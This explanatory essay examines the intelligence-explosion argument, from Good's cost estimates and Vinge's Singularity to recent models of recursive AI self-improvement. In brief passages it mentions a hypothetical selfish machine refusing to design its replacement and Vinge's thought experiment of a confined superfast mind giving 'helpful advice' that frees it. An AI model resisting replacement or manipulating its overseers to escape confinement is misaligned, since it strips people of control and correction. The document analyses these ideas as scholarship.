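# The Intelligence Explosion Argument: Good, Vinge and the Limits of Computing

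## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would have to be true for one to happen?

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that comes from machines designing better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities, could design machines better than itself and leave human intelligence far behind. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, had already told a BBC radio audience that machines might outstrip people. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a date range for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity.

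For decades the argument was about machines that nobody could build. AI companies now use their own systems to write much of the code for the next ones, and economists and computer scientists have begun to work out the conditions under which this process would speed up or slow down.

### The feedback loop

Unlike a kettle, an AI system can help design its successor, because designing AI systems is intellectual work and AI systems can do intellectual work. Researchers build a system and use it to write code, propose experiments and analyse results. With that help, they build the next system sooner or make it more capable than it would have been. They then use the new system for the same work, which it does better, and this speeds up or improves the system after it.

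This loop can run through several kinds of improvement. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists better chip designs, better tools for making chips, cheaper or more effective training for the next model, and changes that a model makes to itself or to the software around it. Some of these take much longer than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an improvement in software can be used almost immediately, whereas an improvement in hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. They therefore concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and methods drive the whole process while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

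Ord compares the loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, so the volume climbs in steps. If the two were thirty metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second. In AI research, a step can last months or years. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time".

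The comparison also shows why a feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion. A speaker howls only if the sound comes back louder than it went out; with the amplifier turned down, the echo dies away. Feedback is common in technology and usually has no dramatic effect. For example, better computer chips have long run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips (Chan and colleagues). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

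Many writers call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found people using the phrase in conflicting senses. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, others only to feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential, and others only to full autonomy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it in the last sense in *When AI builds itself*, to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds "We are not there yet". Full autonomy and explosive growth can occur separately, because a fully automatic laboratory might make slower and slower progress while one that still has people in it might accelerate.

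### Three ways for a machine to be better

"Better" can mean at least three things here, and the argument runs differently for each.

A machine can improve on its predecessor by doing the same reasoning in less time. If a chain of reasoning takes a researcher ten days, a machine of equal ability and ten times the speed finishes it in one. But faster reasoning doesn't shorten the wait for results, so an experiment that occupies a computer for three months still takes three months.

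A company can also run more copies of its system. If it halves the computation each copy needs, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's do, a single leading developer's hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But copies can't easily divide up work in which each step depends on the one before, and they may repeat each other's work. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that copies of similar models draw on the same range of ideas, so each additional copy adds less, and that somebody or something has to find useful tasks for them all. He doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 tasks for AI agents every day.

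Finally, a machine can think better, for example by recognising which experiment is worth running or finding an idea that its predecessors would have missed regardless of their number or how long they had. Good's argument is about this kind of improvement, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Much of the recent mathematical work leaves it out. Economists' models commonly track how efficiently an AI system uses computation, and therefore how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord says that such models describe a "labour explosion" and that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He also thinks the labour models may give a lower bound, since a developer with abundant machine labour could always use some of it to make the machines cleverer.

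### The four conditions

**Machines can do the design work.** This condition starts the loop, and it can be met partly or fully. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it fully met when AI can improve technology on its own at least as well as human researchers can, at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change. Well before that point, AI systems can do part of the work while people do the rest.

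Lambert doubts that the things machines do well are the ones that matter for building better models. Present systems are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a fixed test. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse, which he regards as a different skill. If he is right, a system could steadily improve at the tasks people set it but get little better at producing its successor.

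**Each gain in intelligence must produce enough further gain.** The returns to intelligence, meaning how much further improvement a given gain produces, have to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. If a new system makes its laboratory 10% more productive, but the next improvement takes 20% more work because the easy discoveries have already been made, that improvement takes longer than the last one did. If the system instead makes the laboratory 20% more productive and the next improvement takes only 10% more work, it arrives sooner.

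Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the gain that feeds back into the next round of improvement with the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive generations if the number is above one, and its effects fade if the number is below one. Only the part of a gain that reaches the successor counts, so if a system proposes 1,000 changes and the laboratory can check 50, the other 950 contribute nothing.

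Cunningham and colleagues use economics to reach a closely related threshold. In their version, the loop has two links. Better methods have to make systems more capable, and more capable systems have to speed up the search for better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the two links, so it can be weaker than it looks. If each link passes on half of a proportional gain, only a quarter of the gain remains after a full loop.

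A graph of AI progress may not show whether AI development is self-amplifying. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or researchers speed up development without changing the reproduction number. AI can therefore improve very fast without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow to notice.

**The cost and time needed to build each successor do not grow faster than the machines improve.** If a machine is twice as productive a designer as its predecessor, but its successor takes four times as much work to design, the second generation takes twice as long as the first, even though every machine is better than the one before. Similarly, a company that pays ten times as much for each new generation will eventually stop, unless the machines also earn more or make the next generation cheaper.

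Developing a new AI model takes time for training as well as design, and Chan and colleagues single out training runs, which can last three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. In Burtsev's model, once research is fast enough, extra research effort no longer speeds up the amplification, and only a shorter development cycle does.

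**No outside input runs short.** AI research needs compute, meaning the hardware and processing used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. It also needs data and, for now, human judgement. If a laboratory has plenty of machine researchers but too few chips for their experiments, adding more researchers helps little. If half the time on a project goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, even a machine that writes the code instantly only doubles the project's speed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Lambert applies it to AI research.

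Researchers disagree about how restrictive this condition is. Cunningham and colleagues list possible shortages of human labour, data, and compute for training, experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. They also describe a way to ease shortages, in which more capable systems bring in more revenue, which buys chips and data. In a note on the same work, METR's researchers say they do not find the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

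Anyone who describes an intelligence explosion "without friction" is assuming that the last three conditions hold. Friction is anything that makes the next improvement slower or more expensive, such as harder problems, successors that cost more to build, or scarce compute. Good wrote that once the first condition held there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote him as an example of treating full automation of research as sufficient, and reply that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck holds up the loop. The conditions can also partly offset one another. For example, a large enough gain in ability can make up for a more expensive successor, though a complete lack of some necessary input is harder to overcome.

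### Slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The balance between gains and friction determines what kind of growth the loop produces. The simplest way to tell the kinds apart is by how long each doubling of ability takes, whether ability is measured by a machine's speed, its efficiency or something else.

In slowing growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited period, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, the first doubling takes two years for each kind of growth.

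| Kind of growth | Time for each doubling | Time to grow 8-fold | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years … | 14 years | 2,046 years |
| Exponential | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years … | 6 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months … | 3½ years | about a day and a half short of 4 years |

The hyperbolic series comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 argument Ord retells. Solomonoff supposed that AI systems did the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of these AI researchers and halve the wait for the next doubling. Waits of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed. The argument assumes that later chips take no more work to design than earlier ones, and that factories can produce a new generation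 in a month, then a day, then a second.

Growth doesn't necessarily reach infinity by a particular date just because each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the doublings took two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, with the nth doubling taking two years divided by n. Growth would eventually outpace any exponential, but the total time would still increase without limit. Ord thinks recent models of AI progress have neglected this kind of growth.

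Cunningham and colleagues tie these patterns to the strength of the feedback. If friction outweighs the gains, growth slows. If the two cancel exactly, growth is exponential, which economists call a knife-edge case because a small change in either direction upsets it. If the gains outweigh friction, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs. The balance can shift as the work goes on. Software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once, so an acceleration that depended on improving it would then end.

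### A very large acceleration and an infinite one

Much argument about the intelligence explosion goes wrong because people use the term for two different claims. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues count something as an explosion only if AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, and this is probably the most common position. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real machine's abilities would become infinite. He takes the infinity in the formula as a sign that the formula must fail before the date when it predicts infinity, because some limit it left out has taken over.

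Physical resources are finite, which refutes the infinite claim but has very little bearing on the other one. A process could follow the hyperbolic row of the table for ten doublings, improving a thousandfold in under four years, and then hit a hard limit and stop for good.

A large acceleration needs the four conditions to hold only for as long as it lasts. An infinite explosion needs them at every step without end, including a generation time that shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. The large acceleration is therefore much more plausible, but it is also a much vaguer idea, since one that stopped after one or two doublings would meet the economists' test while it lasted and might still leave human researchers ahead.

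## What did Good assume about the cost of a cleverer machine?

Good predicted a large acceleration, not an infinite one. He explained in a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected machines to take over the hardest scientific problems, and medicine to make "giant strides every month".

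Whether an intelligence explosion would happen depended partly on cost. Good guessed how much the first clever machine would cost and how much more a cleverer one would cost. He published three slightly inconsistent versions of these guesses between 1959 and 1965.

### From a lizard to Newton

The earliest version comes from a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million. People could then use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some "critical size". If so, builders would pay almost the whole price before they had a useful machine, and they would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He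 therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

In 1962 Good divided the cost into steps. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, where "latent" meant what a creature could achieve with the right upbringing. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much. After that, a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to reach the level of a baby Newton "and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

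Good put no figures on the steps, but hypothetical ones can illustrate them. If the lizard machine cost $10 million and the baby machine fifty times as much, the baby machine would cost $500 million. If the small percentage were 5%, the Newton machine would cost $525 million. Nearly all the money would go on reaching ordinary human ability, and only $25 million on getting from there to genius.

Good based the order of the steps on evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but human beings have existed for only about a million years, so he inferred that most of the difficulty lay in getting as far as the lizard. He did not explain why the last step should be so cheap. The most likely reason is that the brains of a genius and an ordinary person are about the same size and made of the same materials, although their achievements differ enormously.

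Evolutionary time is a poor guide to how hard a step would be for engineers. Good himself had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and pointed out that engineers can select intelligently. Engineers might take a decade over a step that took evolution a billion years, or fail at one that evolution completed quickly. A more serious weakness is that there is no natural example of a mind as far above Newton's as Newton's was above a lizard's. The comparison therefore gives no basis for estimating how hard the next step would be, and an intelligence explosion would consist of many steps beyond Newton's level.

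The price also leaves out the education the machine would need before it could design anything. Good expected people to train it as they bring up a child, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it, but he did not estimate how long this would take. Human scientists need more than twenty years of education. A machine with very fast components might learn sooner, but people would set the pace for as long as they taught it. If every successor had to be educated from scratch, that time would be part of each cycle in which one machine designs the next.

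### Twice the price of a human mind

In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one, "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". He argued that nobody would stop at human level, because the extra money would buy a level of intelligence that human reproduction could not produce.

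The doubling is compatible with the small percentage Good gave in 1962. An ultraintelligent machine must far surpass every human being, including Newton, so one would expect it to add more to the cost than the few per cent needed to match Newton. In both cases Good assumed that cost rises slowly with intelligence around the human level. He offered no calculation for either figure.

Some of Good's own figures suggest that spending more on neurons alone would not be enough. He noted that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" At a fixed price per neuron, a whale's brain would cost about three times as much as a human one, well over the doubling he thought sufficient. In the 1959 lecture he had mentioned that the chimpanzee's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has almost as many neurons as the human cortex. Brains with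 similar numbers of neurons can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, and a brain with many more may be no cleverer. If doubling the cost buys ultraintelligence, much of the benefit has to come from better organisation, which has no obvious price per unit.

Even if Good was right about the doubling, it covers only one step. If every successor needed twice as much hardware as the machine before it, then at constant prices the tenth successor would cost 1,024 times as much as the first machine. An explosion would soon become unaffordable unless the machines also made hardware cheaper, so it matters that the 1962 machine was to design something "far more economical" as well as larger.

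Good assumed that the machines would find ways to make hardware cheaper, but he did not say how large the savings would have to be or why they should continue. Suppose the first machine costs $500 million and each successor needs twice as much hardware as the machine before it. If each machine cuts the price of hardware by 20%, its successor costs 1.6 times as much as it did, and the tenth successor costs about $55 billion. If each machine cuts the price by 60%, the tenth successor costs about $54 million. Each successor costs less than the last only if the price of hardware falls by more than half per generation.

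Good might also have given Bowden a different answer. In 1962 he had observed that machines could communicate well enough to act as a single machine, while the members of a human committee have to rely on speech, which is slow. Several machines joined in this way might be worth more than the same number of people, even if no single machine was cleverer than a person. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of machine researchers on one company's hardware is a modern version of this idea. But this argument depends on the number of machines, whereas Good's reply to Bowden was about better thinking.

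### What the first machine would cost, and when

In a study of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) gives Good's 1962 cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars. That is about $500 million, with a margin of error from about $50 million to about $5 billion. Good's estimates changed considerably over the years.

| Year | Good's date for the machine | Good's cost |
|---|---|---|
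| 1959 | 13 to 30 years ahead, or about 1972 to 1989 | $100 million |
| 1962 | 1978 | about $50 million to $5 billion |
| 1965 | more probably than not within the twentieth century | $100 billion to simulate every neuron in a brain |

The largest change between Good's 1962 and 1965 estimates is in the price of a neuron. In 1962 he estimated that the human cortex had some 10 billion neurons, so a machine costing $500 million would cost five cents per neuron. In 1965 he allowed $10 for each artificial neuron, 200 times as much, and arrived at $100 billion for a whole brain.

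In 1962 Good thought he might have overestimated the cost, because he expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. If one component could do the work of a million neurons, 10,000 components could replace 10 billion neurons. At ten dollars each, they would cost $100,000.

By 1965 Good thought this saving unlikely, because a brain does so many things at the same time. He estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. Even with only a thousand synapses per neuron, a computer that handled them one at a time, at a billion a second, would need about an hour and twenty minutes to process them all once, while real neurons can fire again after roughly a thousandth of a second. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel",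 with a vast number of components working at once. He suggested connecting them with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, which would link any two artificial neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency.

Good wasn't certain of this. Neurons are unreliable, and he thought the brain must keep spare capacity to compensate. A machine made of reliable parts might therefore need far fewer operations than the brain. But if an ultraparallel design was necessary, a builder would have to pay for a great many components. Good thought even a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar store of information would add little to that expense.

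Good's predicted dates were too early. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and according to Muehlhauser his central date was by then about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine had been built by the end of the century, or by 2004. The missed dates suggest that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. They don't test his prediction about what would happen afterwards, since no ultraintelligent machine existed to design a successor.

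He was more accurate about the kind of machine. The 1965 paper describes a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability that learns partly through positive and negative reinforcement. This broadly resembles the leading AI systems of the 2020s.

### What the machine would be worth

A hundred billion dollars was an enormous sum in 1965, and Good asked whether spending that much could be worthwhile. He started from an estimate by a writer named Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and he made that amount a unit, the keynes. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than one man, and because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, Good thought valuing it at a million keynes, or a megakeynes, might not be extravagant.

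Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes. That is £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. This is within his 1962 range but only 0.28% of the hundred billion dollars. He wrote that even this much might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

A gamble breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the prize equals the stake. Here the stake is a thousandth of a keynes and the prize is a million keynes, so the break-even chance is one in a billion. This figure is calculated from Good's two values. He printed his own probability, but the online transcription of the paper garbles its exponent.

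Good wrote that the machine's value would be huge "although the sign is uncertain", and he mentioned that the human race might become redundant. Suppose a working machine had a 51% chance of bringing a megakeynes of benefit and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. The expected gain would shrink to a fiftieth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance would rise to one in 20 million. At even odds, no stake would be worth paying. The case for spending the money therefore depends on how confident people are that the machine will be beneficial, and Good gave no probability for that.

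The valuation also applies only to the first machine. A government might pay a hundred billion dollars for a machine worth a megakeynes, then find that its successor cost ten times as much and was hardly any better.

### Good's doubts

Good considered several reasons why extra intelligence might be harder to get than he hoped. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise and so become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can grow too large. That would explain why people in general are not much more intelligent, and why genius is allied to madness. He preferred other explanations: geniuses and madmen often suffer ill treatment in their youth, neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a person with a larger head might be top-heavy. The last limit would not apply to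 a machine, which does not have to support a head.

This doubt appears only in a note, but it could weaken an argument in the main text. Good considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he gave much the same answer to a science-fiction story about a machine that wanted to keep its job. If large brains are hard to organise, a machine that grows by adding equipment will run into that problem sooner than one that finds a better design.

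R. A. Fairthorne also warned Good privately that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. He compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. Doubling every dimension of a bridge makes it eight times as heavy but gives its supports only four times the cross-section, so a full-sized bridge may collapse even though a small model of it stands. Similarly, a method might work in a small network but fail in a large one. The opposite error is also possible, since a builder who tested only machines below Good's critical size would conclude that the method was useless.

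Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages, and writing music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of explosive progress would then lie with specially bred men and women, who might even find a way to remove the ceiling.

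The ceiling Good had in mind is below the level of human genius and would prevent an explosion from starting. If the ceiling were above that level, machines could overtake every human being, improve for a few generations and then stop. We can't infer from his odds how likely that is.

An editor of the book in which the essay appeared also suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the general point still holds. Designing the next machine might be a problem of this kind, in which case a cleverer machine wouldn't necessarily do it much faster.

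### Does an explosion follow?

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted Good's statement of it in 1993. The argument depends on a single inference, that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would also be better at it than people.

If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine as well as they could, a much better designer could presumably improve on it. But for every later machine to design a better one too, a better designer must always be able to produce a better design than a worse designer can. This assumption fails if there is a best possible design. Just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses can't beat each other, two designers who can both find the best possible machine will build the same one.

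Even an endless series of improvements may not add up to much. Suppose that on some scale of intelligence the best human designer scores 5 and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 10. It designs a successor that scores 11, a gain of 1. The next machine gains 1/2, the one after that gains 1/4, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores run 11, 11.5, 11.75, 11.875 and never reach 12. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet the entire series improves on the first machine by less than 20%. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far ahead of people, so people were already far behind before the first successor existed.

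Good therefore also had to assume that each gain in intelligence makes the next one large enough to keep the process going. That depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a fixed fraction *q* of the one before, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − *q*). With a first gain of 1, the total is 2 when *q* is 0.5, 10 when *q* is 0.9, and 100 when *q* is 0.99. If *q* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

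Improvement can continue without limit and still be too slow to count as an explosion. If successive generations gain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10, or 12,367 years at one generation a year.

The halving series shows that Good's conclusion does not follow from what he wrote, but the conclusion could still be true. By "explosive" he meant only much faster progress than any science had seen, which is possible even if the series is bounded. Points on a scale of intelligence may bear little relation to what a machine can achieve. If a machine that scored just under 12 made discoveries a thousand times as fast as one that scored 10, science would accelerate enormously even though the scores had almost stopped rising. How much further improvement a gain in intelligence produces is an empirical question, and most of the evidence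 was gathered long after Good wrote.

Good's discussion of the explosion gives no formula relating a machine's intelligence to that of its successor, or to the time and money needed to build that successor. His 1965 paper contains plenty of mathematics, but it deals with probability, the meaning of statements and the recall of memories. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would be responsible for later designs, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Decades later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed the missing relationship in terms of growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", and he still classed it as an open problem.

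## What did Vinge mean by the Singularity?

Vinge added a date to Good's argument, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and a claim about the limits of prediction. He argued that after the Singularity, when minds greater than human ones exist, people can no longer foresee events by reasoning from the past. He did not supply the formula missing from Good's argument.

### From von Neumann to *Omni*

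In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for example by jumping or rising to infinity. Vinge knew of nobody who had applied the word to technical progress before the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

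In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's account but thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential feature of the Singularity was a mind greater than a human one. Without it, he thought, people would get technical riches faster than they could absorb them.

Vinge himself first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word column in the magazine *Omni*, the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the transition would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He believed the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world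 to stay intelligible.

### The argument of 1993

Ten years later Vinge set out the argument at length in an essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer more intelligent than humans. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

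Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for the approaches that build on people through networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

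Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he also wrote that all of them except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which makes this reason weaker than it looks. Suppose each of the four routes had an even chance of success. If they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 94%. If the three that depend on hardware succeeded or failed together, it would be 75%.

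Vinge also based his predicted date on hardware. He observed that it had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for several decades, and largely for that reason he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

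Vinge did not show how he derived the range from the curve. The essay's nearest thing to a calculation is his report of a workshop in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. These dates are close to Vinge's, but they cover only hardware. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware reached the brain's level towards the end of Moravec's range, this delay would push the Singularity past 2030. For Vinge's dates to hold, hardware would have to improve fairly fast or the software would have to follow soon after.

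Vinge then argued that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human minds were driving it. He saw no reason why these minds would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Good had claimed that each machine could design a better one, and Vinge added that each would take less time to arrive than the last.

Vinge supported this claim with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each variation by whether the creatures that have it live or die. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would produce another leap of the same kind. The analogy supports one large acceleration better than a series of ever-shorter steps, because imagination overtook natural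 selection only once. Simulation also saves time only when its predictions are correct.

Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the change would sweep away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. At this point people would have to discard their models of the future. In 2001 he gave the reason more simply, saying that "the creative impetus would not be from us", as the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records. In 1998 he told his critics that he did not mean anything would become infinite.

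Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so large that a government which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism is a little unfair, because Good had mentioned that the human race might become redundant.

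### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while discussing whether people could keep one safely confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and still use their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

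Vinge called this kind of fast thinking **weak superhumanity**, because the mind differs from a human one only in speed. He guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind.

**Strong superhumanity** is a better kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what this would be like, so he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He plainly expected that it would not, although he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge, enlarge and shrink parts of themselves. He thought the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume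 separate and lasting selves.

The dog example is less persuasive for people than for dogs, because people can write down what they learn and build on it. Ordinary human minds got from Newton's physics to modern electronics in about three centuries. A million-fold speed-up would fit three centuries of thinking into less than three hours. In a subject that needs few experiments, a team of minds that were faster than ours but no smarter might achieve things that looked like strong superhumanity to everyone else.

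The distinction also exposes a gap in Vinge's own argument. Better hardware most directly makes a mind faster, so the hardware curve is mainly evidence for the weak kind, and only if somebody has written a program of human quality to run on the hardware. The analogy with evolution is also about speed. Yet Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering the strong kind, and his claim that people would not understand that world depends on the strong kind. To get from a fast mind to a better one, somebody has to find the equivalent of the clever rewiring, and we can't estimate how long that would take from a graph of computer speeds.

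### Is the future beyond it unknowable?

In a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to 1995, Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about the idea. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that he had invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join in for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, whose members were interested in using technology to overcome human limitations.

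In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had argued that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman creature is no deeper than a person's but acts on the results of far more complicated unconscious processing. Such a creature would be a lot like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

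In posts on the list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) tested the analogies behind the word "unknowable". One common analogy was that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects. The programmer Hal Finney replied that insects deal with us fairly well in the few ways that matter to them. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around us. None of them understands anything about human life, but evolution has given each a working model of the world. By the same reasoning, people might correctly predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

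Finney's argument refutes the claim that people could know nothing at all, but it should not reassure anyone much. An inborn model of the world can fail when the world changes, as the dodo's did when sailors arrived.

Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the Singularity would always remain in the future, like a horizon, because people's intelligence would grow as they approached it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred his own word, because "horizon" suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. He compared the change to an embryo developing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the difference is so large that the description seems wrong.

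Damien Sullivan thought that the Singularity had, in one sense, already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies design and build them. A chief executive of ordinary intelligence makes decisions after other people have done a superhuman amount of work. Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individuals' lives but to change such organisations much less, mainly by making them more efficient.

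In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied after Vinge's replies that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and Hanson made timing the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of progress might produce superhuman minds and a world we can hardly picture. But Vinge was suggesting that such minds would appear within decades and then transform the world within a few years.

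Hanson took Vinge's analogy with evolution to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. And computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

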